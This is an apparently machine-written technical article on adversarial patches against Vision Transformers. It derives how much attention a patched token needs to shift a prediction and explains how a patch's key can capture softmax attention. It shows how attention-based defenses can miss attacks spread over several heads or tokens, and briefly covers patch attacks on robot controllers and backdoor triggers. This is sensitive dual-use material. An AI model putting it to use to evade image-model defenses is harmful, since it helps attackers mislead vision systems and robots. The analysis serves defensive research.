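# The coupling between attention magnitude and adversarial effectiveness in Vision Transformers

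## Vision Transformers, adversarial patches and the claim about attention

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts a picture into small squares, represents each square by a vector, and mixes those vectors through an operation called attention. An adversarial patch is a small region of the picture whose pixels an attacker has chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. The patch covers only some of the squares, so its effect has to spread to the rest of the network, which in a ViT happens mainly through attention. Several researchers have concluded that a working patch usually receives a lot of attention, and some have built defenses that find and suppress regions that do. Whether the conclusion holds depends on how the model computes attention and on which of the several quantities called "attention" is measured.

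### One image through a ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) set out the standard Vision Transformer design. Its ViT-B/16 model ("B" for the base size, 16 for the side of each square in pixels) divides a 224×224-pixel image into a 14×14 grid of 196 squares. Researchers also call these squares "patches", but they are different from adversarial patches.

Each square holds 16×16 pixels in three colors, or 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector, also of length 768, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the square's position in the grid to produce a token. There is also a class token, which doesn't correspond to any square. It starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the other tokens as they pass through the layers. The first of the twelve layers therefore receives 197 tokens, 196 for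 the squares and one class token.

Every layer begins with attention, which runs in twelve parallel copies called heads. In each head the model computes three short vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine how strongly the two match, and the value is the content that passes between them. For a receiving token *i*, one head computes

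$$o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{197}A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{197}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $q_i$ is the query of the receiving token, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token *j*, the index *m* runs over all 197 tokens, and *d* is the dimension of these vectors, 64 in this model. The scaled dot product $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$ is the attention logit. The softmax exponentiates the receiving token's 197 logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The head's output for token *i*, $o_i$, is the average of the values weighted by $A_{ij}$.

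Because the weights add up to 1, a token can gain weight only if others lose it. An even split would give each token 1/197, or about 0.005. One head's weights fill a table of 197 rows and 197 columns. Row *i* shows how much token *i* takes from each token, and column *j* shows how much each token takes from token *j*. With twelve heads in each of twelve layers, a single image produces 144 such tables.

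The layer then joins the twelve head outputs, passes them through another linear map and adds the result to the token's existing vector. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, a weight of 0.90 accounts for 90% of the mixture in one head's contribution to the update, but much less than 90% of the resulting token. A small two-layer network, the MLP, then processes each token separately and has its own residual connection. The normalization steps before attention and the MLP also work token by token, so attention is the only step that moves content between tokens.

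At the end, the model normalizes the class token and a linear classifier turns it into a score for each class. With this readout, a patch can change the prediction only if its content reaches the class token, either directly or through other tokens. Some ViTs average the 196 square tokens instead, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that both readouts work about equally well once each has a suitable learning rate. Under averaging, a token that covers the patch contributes 1/196 of the final average directly, even if no other token attends to it in any layer.

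### The patch and the attacker

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack for convolutional networks, the older family of image models, which process images with local filters. The patches worked in any scene and despite a range of changes in their appearance. A person could print one, place it beside an object and photograph the two together, and the classifier would output the class the attacker had chosen.

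A later and more formal definition, from Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, is the one that suits ViTs best. The attacker looks for the patch *p* that solves

$$\max_{p}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathcal{F}(x,p,L)),\,y\big)$$

where *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *L* the location, $\mathcal{F}$ the operation that overwrites that location with the patch, *f* the model and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The pixels of *p* may take any value that an image can hold. In practice the attacker starts from random pixels and repeatedly nudges them in the direction that increases $\mathcal{L}$. That takes a white-box attacker, one who can see the model's internals, including the outputs of its intermediate layers. The patch need not be inconspicuous.

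Lovisotto and colleagues used patches of 16×16 pixels, 0.5% of a 224×224 image, and aligned them with the grid so that each patch filled exactly one square. This made one of the 197 tokens adversarial. Shifting the patch a few pixels both horizontally and vertically would make it overlap four squares, giving the attacker partial control over four tokens.

The other classic attack may alter every pixel in the image, but each by so little that a person sees no change. Such attacks depend on precise control of the input, as *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) points out, so they transfer badly to physical objects. But an attacker can optimize a patch over random scalings, rotations and lighting, then print it as a sticker.

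The two attacks can also affect attention differently. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared them on DeiT-S, a small ViT. A faint perturbation limited to 0.003 per pixel left the attention maps close to those of the clean image in every layer, while a single unrestricted patch changed them a lot. Part of this contrast comes from the design, because the patch attack explicitly rewards attention to the patch. Faint perturbations can also be designed to target attention. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes such an attack on detection transformers, which are models that locate objects. The attack directly optimizes the attention weights through an imperceptible change to the image.

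Adversarial patches can still fool ViTs trained with newer methods. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four ViT-B/16 models to distinguish pictures with people from pictures without them, then optimized patches with creases like those in clothing. They counted an attack as successful when the model no longer recognized a person.

| Model, with its pretraining as Cools and colleagues describe it | Attack success rate |
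|---|---|
| ViT, labeled images from the larger ImageNet-21k | 40.04% |
| DINOv3, a later version of DINO | 65.17% |
| ViT, labeled images from the smaller ImageNet-1k | 66.40% |
| DINO, trained without labels on ImageNet-1k | 99.97% |

Cools and colleagues credit the larger dataset for the lowest rate. They may be right, but the four models differ in several respects at once, so the effect of the dataset can't be isolated. The size of the patches is a bigger concern. They started at 128×128 pixels, nearly a third of the image, and covered 30 to 60% of it in the tests. A patch of the starting size covers 64 squares when aligned with the grid. The study didn't compare the patches with random noise of equal size, so the models may have failed in some cases because the patch hid the person, not because of its specific pixel pattern. All the tests were digital. The study is good evidence that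 realistic-looking patches still defeat current ViTs, but it provides little evidence about what a single adversarial token can do.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports trials on a real robot arm. The controller was OpenVLA-7B, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. A printed 18×18 cm patch in the workspace cut the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. A robot controller is not an image classifier, but the patch had to work through an ordinary camera.

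### Which number is "attention"?

Papers on this subject use the word for at least five quantities, and the five can disagree badly about the same token.

Suppose that in one layer of a ViT-B/16, the class token gives one square token an attention weight of 0.90 in one head and 0.005 in the other eleven. Suppose also that the remaining 196 tokens, including the square token itself, give it 0.005 in every head, which is about the 1/197 it would get if attention were spread evenly.

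| Quantity | How to get it | Value for this token |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in one head | Read one cell of one table | 0.90 |
| Class token's row | Average the class token's weight over the twelve heads | 0.08 |
| Column sum | Add the weights from all receiving tokens in all heads | 12.7, where the mean over tokens is 12 |
| Logit | Take the match before the softmax | About 7.5 above the rest, if the rest are equal |
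| Attention rollout | Average over heads, mix half and half with the residual, multiply across layers | 0.04 from this layer alone |

In the strongest head, the class token takes in almost everything from this token. Averaged over all 12 heads, the class token's attention to it falls to (0.90 + 11 × 0.005)/12, or about 0.08, which is still sixteen times the even share. The token's column sum, however, barely differs from its neighbors', so a detector that ranked tokens by column sum could easily miss it, while one that examined each head separately would detect it.

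None of these measures is correct in general. The class token's row suits the last layer, because the prediction comes from the class token and no other row in that layer can affect it. In earlier layers, a patch can also feed other square tokens, which pass its content to the class token some layers later. The column sum includes this indirect route, but it also counts receiving tokens that may have no bearing on the prediction. Fu and colleagues measure a token's importance by the column sum over all heads and receiving tokens. Lovisotto and colleagues work on logits instead, in one version that targets all receiving tokens and another that targets only the class token.

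Logits, unlike attention weights, do not have to sum to a fixed total, so a token's weight can fall while its logit stays the same. A token whose logit is 5 above those of 196 equal competitors gets a weight of about 0.43. If the logit of one competitor then rises to 10 above those of the other competitors, the first token's weight falls below 0.01.

Attention heads have been found to disagree in practice. *DetectViT* (2026) studies backdoors, where an attacker tampers with a model during training so that a trigger in the image later causes an error. In three attacks that used a patch as the trigger, all heads converged on it, and agreement among heads was enough to detect it almost perfectly. In a fourth attack, which blends a faint trigger into the image, only some heads shifted their attention, and the agreement signal failed completely. Comparing how concentrated the attention was in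 different heads caught 96% of these triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 3%. A backdoored model has learned to respond to its trigger, so the result does not carry over directly to patches against an untampered model, but it does show that averaging over heads can hide a change that occurs in only some of them.

Attention rollout tries to follow content through the whole network. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads of each layer, mix the result in equal parts with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiply the matrices of successive layers. The product estimates how much of each input token ends up in each token at a later layer. They tested it on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, blanking out one word at a time to measure each word's importance. The class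 token's raw attention had a rank correlation with that importance of 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. Rollout reached 0.71 in the last layer. On a second text model, a sentiment classifier, they compared both measures with input gradients, and rollout had almost no advantage, with both correlations near 0.1.

Rollout is sometimes a better guide than raw attention, but it remains an approximation. The half-and-half mix is a convention, and the calculation leaves out both the values and the MLP. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise distinguishes propagation under rollout from what happens to the model's internal vectors. Rollout also ignores the predicted class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes. It estimates only how much a square contributes to the class token. This is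 a limitation when studying patches, because a contribution that supports the right answer can look the same as one that overturns it.

### The coupling, and three ways to read it

Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo (July 2026) made the claim most explicitly in *Adversarial Decoys*: "adversarial tokens often need to attract substantial attention to influence the prediction". They call this a strong coupling between attention and adversarial effectiveness, and say defenses exploit it by suppressing highly attended tokens. In their own experiments, however, much of the attack survives when a second patch draws the high attention scores elsewhere.

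"Need" suggests that high attention is a necessary condition. On that reading, no patch can flip a prediction from a token that receives little attention from the others, and a defender who removes the most attended tokens removes every working patch, along with any useful content in those tokens. One successful patch with ordinary attention would refute this strict version. Adding "often" allows for single counterexamples, but the claim is then of little use to a defender if an attacker can produce them at will.

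High attention on the adversarial token might instead be sufficient to cause an error. The formula gives a reason to doubt this because it multiplies the weight by a value. A token with a large weight and a harmless value therefore changes the output little. This reading also matters for false alarms, because if attention alone caused the error, every highly attended token would be suspect.

Alternatively, high attention may accompany a successful attack without causing it. Extreme pixels could produce both an unusual key and a harmful value, without either depending on the other. Attention would then be a fair way to find the patches that current attacks happen to produce, but it would stop working once an attacker had a reason to separate the two effects.

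*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares printable adversarial patches against OpenVLA. Patches optimized only to capture attention made the robot fail more often. So did patches optimized to disrupt the visual features and their match with the instructions, with no attention term in the objective. Even random patches did some harm. An attacker apparently does not have to optimize for attention, but capturing it may still be necessary for an attack to work, since a patch can draw attention without being optimized to do so.

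A direct test of whether the attack needs high attention would cap the attention weight on the adversarial token, leave the patch in place and check whether the error persists. The conclusions would still depend on how the weight is measured, because a cap of 0.10 on the head-averaged weight would not affect the token in the worked example, which receives 0.90 in one head.

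## Why a token's influence depends on the attention it receives

Capping an adversarial token's attention weight limits how far that token can move another token's update. The limit also depends on the adversarial token's value vector. For a single head, the attention formula gives the exact relation.

### One head and one changed token

Consider one head and one receiving token, such as the class token, and suppose a patch changes only token *m*. The receiving token's query stays the same, and so do the keys and values of the other 196 tokens. Token *m* has attention weight *a* and value *v* in the clean image, and *a′* and *v′* in the patched one.

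Each attention logit depends only on the query and one token's key, so the other 196 logits don't change. For these tokens the patch alters only the sum by which the softmax divides, so their weights all grow or shrink by the same factor and keep their proportions. Let $\bar o$ be the mean of the other tokens' values, weighted in those proportions:

$$\bar o=\frac{\sum_{j\neq m}\exp(s_j)\,v_j}{\sum_{j\neq m}\exp(s_j)}$$

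where $s_j$ is the logit of token *j*. Token *m* appears nowhere in this expression, so $\bar o$ is the same with and without the patch. The head's output is then

$$o=(1-a)\,\bar o+a\,v\quad\text{before,}\qquad o'=(1-a')\,\bar o+a'\,v'\quad\text{after,}$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$o'-o=a'(v'-\bar o)-a(v-\bar o).$$

The formula follows exactly from the definition of attention. The term with primes is the patched token's contribution, and the other term subtracts the original token's contribution. For example, in one dimension with $\bar o=1$, suppose a token's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and its value from 2 to 5. The output then moves from 1.1 to 3.0, and the formula gives the same change, 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

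Including the patched token changes the head's output by the product of its attention weight *a′* and its value displacement $v'-\bar o$, the difference between its value and what the head would have output without it. If either factor is zero, the token doesn't change the output.

Engineers use the same identity to save memory in language models. These models store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a "KV cache", and when it grows too large, some entries must be deleted. *CAOTE* (Goel, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that deleting token *m* multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − *a*) and moves the output by *a*/(1 − *a*) times the distance between *v* and the old output *o*. That distance is (1 − *a*) times the distance between *v* and $\bar o$, because *o* already contains a share *a* of *v*, so the change in output equals the removal term above. *PeekKV* (2026) also derives the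 exact change from deleting a single token.

This use also suggests how much the value matters in practice. Goel and colleagues added their score to three methods that rank tokens by attention alone and report better results on long texts, with a gain of more than 30% for one method. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of deletion score in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* but found that it was only a minor refinement. Most of their gain came from computing attention with queries from trial continuations of the text instead of from the prompt. That change alone raised the average score on a benchmark of long-text tasks from 35.87 to 39.81. Attention seems to be a fair stand-in for influence among ordinary tokens, at least when it is computed with the right queries, but an attacker can choose pixels that give a token an unusual value.

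### How far a value can move

If the value displacement had no limit, a patch could make up for a tiny weight with an enormous value. Layer normalization rules this out. Before attention, the model replaces each token's vector *x* with

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\odot\gamma+\beta,$$

as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) writes it. Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the token's own numbers, ε is a tiny constant, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and γ and β are learned vectors that are the same for every token. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, describe the fraction geometrically. It projects the vector onto the space orthogonal to (1, 1, …, 1), then scales the result to length √*D*, where *D* is the number of entries. For the 768 entries of a ViT-B/16 token that length is 27.7.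 Making the token's vector a hundred times longer would therefore gain the attacker almost nothing.

The value is a fixed linear map of this normalized vector, with a matrix $W_V$ and possibly a constant offset, both of which stay the same after training. The offset and β cancel when one value is subtracted from another. Two normalized vectors of length √*D* can be at most 2√*D* apart, so for any other token *j*

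$$\lVert v'-v_j\rVert\le 2\sqrt{D}\;\lVert W_V\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\rVert=B,$$

where the norm of the matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Since $\bar o$ is a weighted mean of the $v_j$, the displacement $v'-\bar o$ can't exceed *B* either. In a ViT-B/16, *B* is 55.4 times the stretch factor.

The limit is loose. An attacker could reach it only if the patched token's normalized vector pointed exactly opposite to those of all the other tokens, along the direction that the matrix stretches most. The attacker also can't choose the weight and the value separately, because the key and the value come from the same normalized vector. Pixels whose key draws the most attention may produce only a moderate displacement, so the largest product an attacker can reach is probably well below the largest weight times *B*.

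Most theoretical work on the stability of attention studies a related quantity, the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio of the change in output to the change in input. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if inputs can be arbitrarily large. For bounded inputs, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the constant grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. Such results suit faint perturbations of the whole image. An upper bound on the values is more useful for patches, because a patch changes its token drastically.

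With that ceiling, the formula gives a minimum attention weight. Suppose the prediction only changes if this head's output moves by at least Δ. Then

$$a'\ge\frac{\Delta-a\,\lVert v-\bar o\rVert}{B}.$$

If the original token received little attention, the subtracted term is small and the minimum is roughly Δ/*B*. But if the patch covers a square that received a lot of attention in the clean image, removing the original content may be enough to move the output by Δ, even if the patched token receives no attention. A large shift therefore requires high attention on the token in either the patched image or the clean one.

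### A worked example

Suppose the displacement can be at most 8 and the head's output has to shift by 2, both invented numbers in the units of the value vectors. The weight on the patched token must then be at least about 2/8, or 0.25. The original token's contribution, at the even share of 1/197, is at most 8/197, or 0.04, which lowers the minimum only slightly, to 0.245.

An attention weight of 0.25 is 49 times the even share of 1/197. To reach that weight against 196 competitors with equal logits, a token needs a logit about 4.2 above theirs, which a patch can achieve by moving its token's key toward the queries. If the patched token's weight stayed at 1/197, its displacement would have to be 394, which is also 49 times the limit.

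| Weight on the patched token | Largest shift, with displacement at most 8 | Displacement needed for a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/197 (even share) | 0.04 | 394 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 7.2 | 2.2 |

The table leaves out the original token's contribution. Its last row shows that a token with a weight of 0.90 can produce a large enough shift with a fairly ordinary value. Capping the weight at 0.10 in this head would limit the shift to 0.8, which is too small in this example.

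The required shift can vary between images because it depends on everything the model computes afterwards and on how far ahead the correct class was to begin with. If a shift of 0.2 were enough, the minimum weight would be 0.025, about five times the even share, and a token with that weight could easily escape notice. The formula therefore gives a different minimum for every image, head and layer, so a defender can't derive a single safe threshold from it.

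For very small changes, the link with attention is even tighter. Differentiating the output with respect to token *m*'s value and logit *s* gives

$$\mathrm{d}o=a\left[\mathrm{d}v+(1-a)(v-\bar o)\,\mathrm{d}s\right].$$

The whole change in the output is proportional to *a*, the attention the token already receives. So when an attacker improves a patch in small steps, a token that starts with a near-even share of attention has little effect on the output at first, whether a step changes its value or its logit.

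Lovisotto and colleagues found that, for a natural image, the part of the gradient that runs through the attention weights in the first six layers of ViT-B had a median size of only 3 to 6% of the part that runs through the values. So an attack that follows the gradient tends to work through the values, as if the weights were almost constant. The weights can still matter for a finished patch, because the gradient describes only tiny changes and a patch can make large ones.

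### What the bound assumes

The derivation considers a single layer and holds the query fixed. For the class token, the assumption of a fixed query holds exactly in the first layer, where the class token is the same for every image. By the second layer, the class token may contain some of the patch's content, which changes its query. Other square tokens may also contain some, which changes $\bar o$. The formula still gives the effect of changing token *m* in that layer with everything else fixed, but it does not bound the combined effect of twelve layers, because several shifts that are each too small to matter might add up.

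It also considers only one head. If all twelve heads of a ViT-B/16 layer pushed the update in the same direction with equal strength, each would need to supply only a twelfth of the shift. In the example, the minimum weight per head would fall from 0.25 to about 0.02, which is four times the even share. Heads are unlikely to agree perfectly, but a detector that looks for one extreme weight could miss an attack that uses several heads. The average weight over heads would be between 0.02 and 0.03 whether the attack used one head or all twelve.

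The derivation assumes that the patch covers a single token. If it covers more, their combined weight replaces *a′* and the weighted mean of their values replaces *v′*. *DropKV* (2026) proves the corresponding result for deleting a set of tokens, and *MomentKV* (2026) shows that the output of attention always splits exactly into the outputs of two groups of tokens, mixed according to the groups' total weights. In the example, four adversarial tokens would need an average weight of only 0.0625. An aligned 128×128-pixel patch, like the starting patches of Cools and colleagues, covers 64 tokens. Their average would be 0.0039, which is below the even share, so a patch that size can satisfy the bound without any of its tokens receiving unusually high attention.

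Another assumption is that the values are bounded, which holds for a standard ViT because of layer normalization and the fixed weights. The prediction must also come from the class token, because if the model averages all the tokens instead, a patched token contributes directly to the output however little attention it receives. Attackers can exploit cases where several of these assumptions fail, and some patches that work without receiving unusually high attention depend on such failures.

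### High attention with little effect

Under these assumptions, a large shift requires a large product of attention weight and displacement, so high attention alone isn't enough. A token with a weight of 0.90 and a displacement of 0.1 contributes only 0.09, less than a twentieth of the shift in the example. If the token's value equals $\bar o$ exactly, the head's output is the same as if the token weren't there. The patch's only effect in this head is then to remove the original token's contribution.

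Earlier work had measured a token's importance by its attention weight. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplied this weight by the length of the token's value vector after the head's output projection, a method they called norm-based analysis. They applied it to BERT, a language model with twelve layers of twelve heads each, using 992 passages from Wikipedia.

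BERT gives large attention weights to the special token that separates two passages of text, but the vectors this token adds to the output are small. Across heads and passages, the rank correlation between the token's attention weight and the length of its value vector was −0.69, so the more attention it received, the shorter its value vector tended to be. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues think these results support an earlier suggestion that BERT attends to the separator when a head has nothing useful to collect.

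Weight times length differs from the displacement in the derivation because it measures values from zero, while the displacement measures them from $\bar o$. If all the values in a head are long but nearly identical, every attended token scores highly, though removing any one of them would change almost nothing. The measure can also miss a large effect, which is more worrying for robustness. Suppose $\bar o$ has length 8, and a patched token has a weight of 0.90 and a value of zero. The norm-based measure gives the token a contribution of zero, yet the token cuts the length of the head's output from about 8 to 0.8. The residual connection preserves what the receiving token already contained, but nearly all the new information from this head is lost. An attacker may be able to cause an error by suppressing the output of heads in this way, with no harmful content in the patched token's value.

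Norm-based analysis therefore works well for showing which tokens supply content. Displacement is a better measure of what a patch can change, preferably calculated after the head's output map, where Bilal and colleagues measure the effect of deleting a token. Even then, the size of the shift doesn't determine whether the prediction changes, because a small shift toward the wrong class may do more harm than a large one in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output.

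### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had already debated how well attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether the words that received the most attention were responsible for a model's answer. Most of the models tested used a recurrent encoder that read the text in both directions, followed by one attention layer and a classifier.

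They first compared attention with the gradient, which measures how sensitive the answer is to each word. With the recurrent encoder, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.37 for movie reviews and only about 0.1 for a set of newsgroup posts. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both.

They then kept the encoded words fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely affected the answer. They also searched for weights that were very different from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model had attended to the word "waste", but moving the attention to "was" gave the same answer. There were exceptions, such as a model that recognized diabetes from a patient's hospital notes. Disturbing its attention changed the answer a lot, probably because a few words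 were decisive.

The derivation may explain why the encoder matters so much. A recurrent encoder mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, so the vectors may become similar, and moving attention between similar vectors changes the output little. Jain and Wallace suspected this mixing too. Tokens in the later layers of a ViT have also exchanged information many times, so attention to a square there is also attention to content from other squares.

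Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an operation closer to the one in the derivation. They set one weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1, which replaces the output *o* with $\bar o$. In models that classified documents, removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But on each of their four datasets, the final decision stayed the same after either removal in at least 84% of documents. They point out that several sentences may support the same class. In that case, the top sentence's value is probably close to the mean of the rest, so its displacement is small.

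Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a model computes its attention weights with parts trained together with the rest of the model, so weights that a researcher sets separately for each text may not be ones that any model would produce. They also argued that an explanation isn't false just because another one is possible. In their experiments, some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On one news dataset, forcing the weights to be equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

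Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models that gave nearly the same predictions as the original with different attention weights, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. They also used both sets of weights to guide a simpler network that saw each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights and 0.503 with the altered ones, so the original weights carried information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation of a decision, but that researchers should be wary of treating it as the only true one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) says both sides of the debate rely mainly on experiments.

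Much of this dispute is about whether high attention implies high influence, and Jain and Wallace's doubts about that seem justified. The claim about patches depends on the converse, that a token with very little attention can't have much influence. Serrano and Smith's results partly support this. In the few cases where removing a random item had more effect than removing the one with the most attention, the difference was nearly always small, and the two weights tended to be close. But ranking items by gradient often gave a smaller set whose removal changed the decision than ranking them by attention did, so some items with less attention mattered more than their weights suggested. These tests also covered only the final attention layer, directly before the classifier, whereas a patch in a ViT can act through earlier layers too.

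## How an adversarial patch draws attention to itself

An attacker can influence attention weights only through the patch's pixels. The pixels determine the key of the patch's token, and the attention that token receives depends on how strongly its key matches a query relative to the keys of all the other tokens.

### The competition in the softmax

Take one receiving token in one head of a ViT-B/16, and suppose the other 196 tokens all have a logit of 0. A token with logit *s* then receives the weight

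$$a=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+196}.$$

| Logit *s* | Attention weight | Increase in weight from raising *s* by another 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.05 points |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.4 points |
| 4 | 22% | 1.7 points |
| 5.28 | 50% | 2.5 points |
| 7 | 85% | 1.2 points |
| 9.87 | 99% | 0.1 points |

The patch's token receives 50% of the attention when its logit has risen by 5.28, the natural logarithm of 196. Each additional unit multiplies the ratio between this token's weight and the combined weight of all the others by 2.72. The ratio starts at 1 to 196, so the first increases add little attention. Raising the logit by 2 is more than a third of the increase needed to reach 50%, but it gives the patch less than 4% of the attention.

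Real competing tokens have unequal logits, which makes the attacker's job harder. If half of the 196 logits were 2 and the other half −2, their average would still be 0, but the patch would need a logit of 6.60 to get half of the attention, because the exponential gives high logits far more influence than low ones.

This model divides dot products by 8, so a logit of 5.28 corresponds to a dot product of about 42 and a logit of 9.87 to one of about 79. A dot product is the query's length times the key's length times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An attacker can therefore raise the logit by lengthening the key, turning it toward the query, or both. According to *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026), the query's length controls how sharply one receiving token concentrates its attention. The key's length affects how much attention a token tends to get from all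 the others, so a token with a very long key can "steal attention globally".

One remedy is to scale every key to length 1, which prevents a logit from exceeding the length of the query. In a small ViT, this raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points under four attacks and by 0.8 points on clean images. These attacks perturbed the whole image. A patch could still turn its key toward the queries, so the benefit against patches may differ.

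### One key and many queries

The patch only has to match one query to capture one receiving token. Capturing most of the 197 tokens is harder, and whether the patch can do so depends on how the queries are arranged.

In the first layer, the patched token's key depends only on the patch's pixels and position, and the patch doesn't change the other tokens' queries. If the key changes by $\Delta k$, the logit for receiving token $i$ changes by $q_i\cdot\Delta k/\sqrt d$. The average change over the receiving tokens is $\bar q\cdot\Delta k/\sqrt d$, where $\bar q$ is the mean query. If the queries point in all directions, $\bar q$ is close to zero, and any change to the key that raises some logits lowers others by about as much. But if the queries form a tight cluster away from zero, moving the key in the direction of $\bar q$ raises nearly all the logits.

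In Lovisotto and colleagues' account, the vulnerability arises because the queries and the keys form two tight clusters that are far apart. All the queries therefore lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so an attacker can move one key out of its cluster toward the queries and make it the best match for most of them at once. Their plots of patched images show this in trained ViTs, but they plotted the head whose attention changed most in each layer, so the effect may be weaker in other heads.

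*AttentionViz* (2023), a tool for plotting queries and keys together, supports part of this account, though it doesn't study attacks. In its plots of two language models and two ViTs, the queries and keys sometimes form well-separated clusters. But the paper also proves that adding the same vector *u* to every key leaves the attention weights unchanged, because it adds $q_i\cdot u/\sqrt d$ to all the logits of receiving token *i*, and the softmax cancels anything added to all logits equally. One could therefore move the whole cluster of keys onto the queries without changing the model's attention. So a model's vulnerability depends on the shared direction of its queries, which is the same wherever the keys are, and not on the distance between the clusters.

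Some heads don't have this arrangement. In one first-layer head of a ViT with 32-pixel squares, *AttentionViz* shows each token's query next to its own key and far from the other tokens, so every token attends to itself. A single key probably can't be close to all of these scattered queries, but the attacker doesn't need every head.

How much attention a patch can draw also depends on the design of the attention layer. Some object detectors use deformable attention, in which each query attends to only a few sampled locations, so no key is available to all queries. *Corrupting Attention* notes that one hijacked token therefore can't draw attention from every query, and that attackers of these models have also had to manipulate where the queries sample.

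In models that combine text and images, a patch can also attract attention from words. *DRIFT* (2026) measures this in π0, a robot controller. When the camera image was clean, 1.7% of the attention from the instruction word "bowl" to the image went to one region. With a patch there, that share rose to 28–33% during the first steps of a failed attempt, although the region covers only 3.5% of the image tokens. These figures are averages over all layers and heads.

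### A controlled experiment

Lovisotto and colleagues built an artificial attention head to find out when one key can receive nearly all the attention from nearly all queries. Each token was a vector of *d* random numbers with mean μ and variance 1. Its query was the vector multiplied by −*w*, and its key was the vector multiplied by *w*. The attacker could change the entries of only one token, each by at most ε. The attack counted as successful if that token's key had an attention weight of at least 0.99 for at least 95% of the queries.

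They then looked for the smallest ε that worked. It fell under three conditions:

- larger projection weights *w*
- a higher dimension *d*
- inputs farther off center, meaning a larger μ in absolute value.

A short calculation shows where these conditions come from. For positive μ, the attack subtracts ε from every entry of the chosen token. This raises the logit for receiving token *i* by

$$\frac{w^2\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\sum_{n=1}^{d}x_{in},$$

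where $x_{in}$ are the entries of that token. Across receiving tokens, the rise has a mean of $w^2\varepsilon\mu\sqrt d$ and a standard deviation of $w^2\varepsilon$. All three quantities appear in the mean. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, $\mu\sqrt d$, indicates how uniformly the queries respond. With 64 dimensions and μ = 0.5 the ratio is 4, so practically every query's logit rises. With μ = 0 the average rise is zero, and the change that attracts half of the queries repels the other half.

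Suppose *w* = 1, the attacked token competes with 196 others, and all the logits start out equal. For the attacked token's logit to rise by at least 9.87 for 95% of the queries, ε must be about 4.2 when μ = 0.5 and about 1.6 when μ = 1. Quadrupling the dimension instead of doubling μ also lowers the required ε to about 1.6. The true thresholds are higher because the competing logits vary. This variation also limits the benefit of a larger *w*, which raises the attacked token's logit but spreads out the competing logits by the same factor.

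Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the effect of μ to the growing distance between the clusters, which is 2*w*μ in each dimension. But μ also moves the mean query away from zero, and the calculation requires only this shift. If the queries were *w* times the token instead of −*w* times, queries and keys would share one cluster, and adding ε to every entry would produce the same rise. One difference is that each token would then match its own key strongly, so the attacked key would compete with a higher score.

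### Do trained models meet the three conditions?

Lovisotto and colleagues argue that they do. The dimension is fairly high by design, and the inputs are usually off center because layer normalization adds the learned vector β. They expect a similar effect from the separate constants that many implementations add to the queries and keys. The constant for the keys can't affect attention because of the cancellation shown in *AttentionViz*, so only the constant for the queries could contribute.

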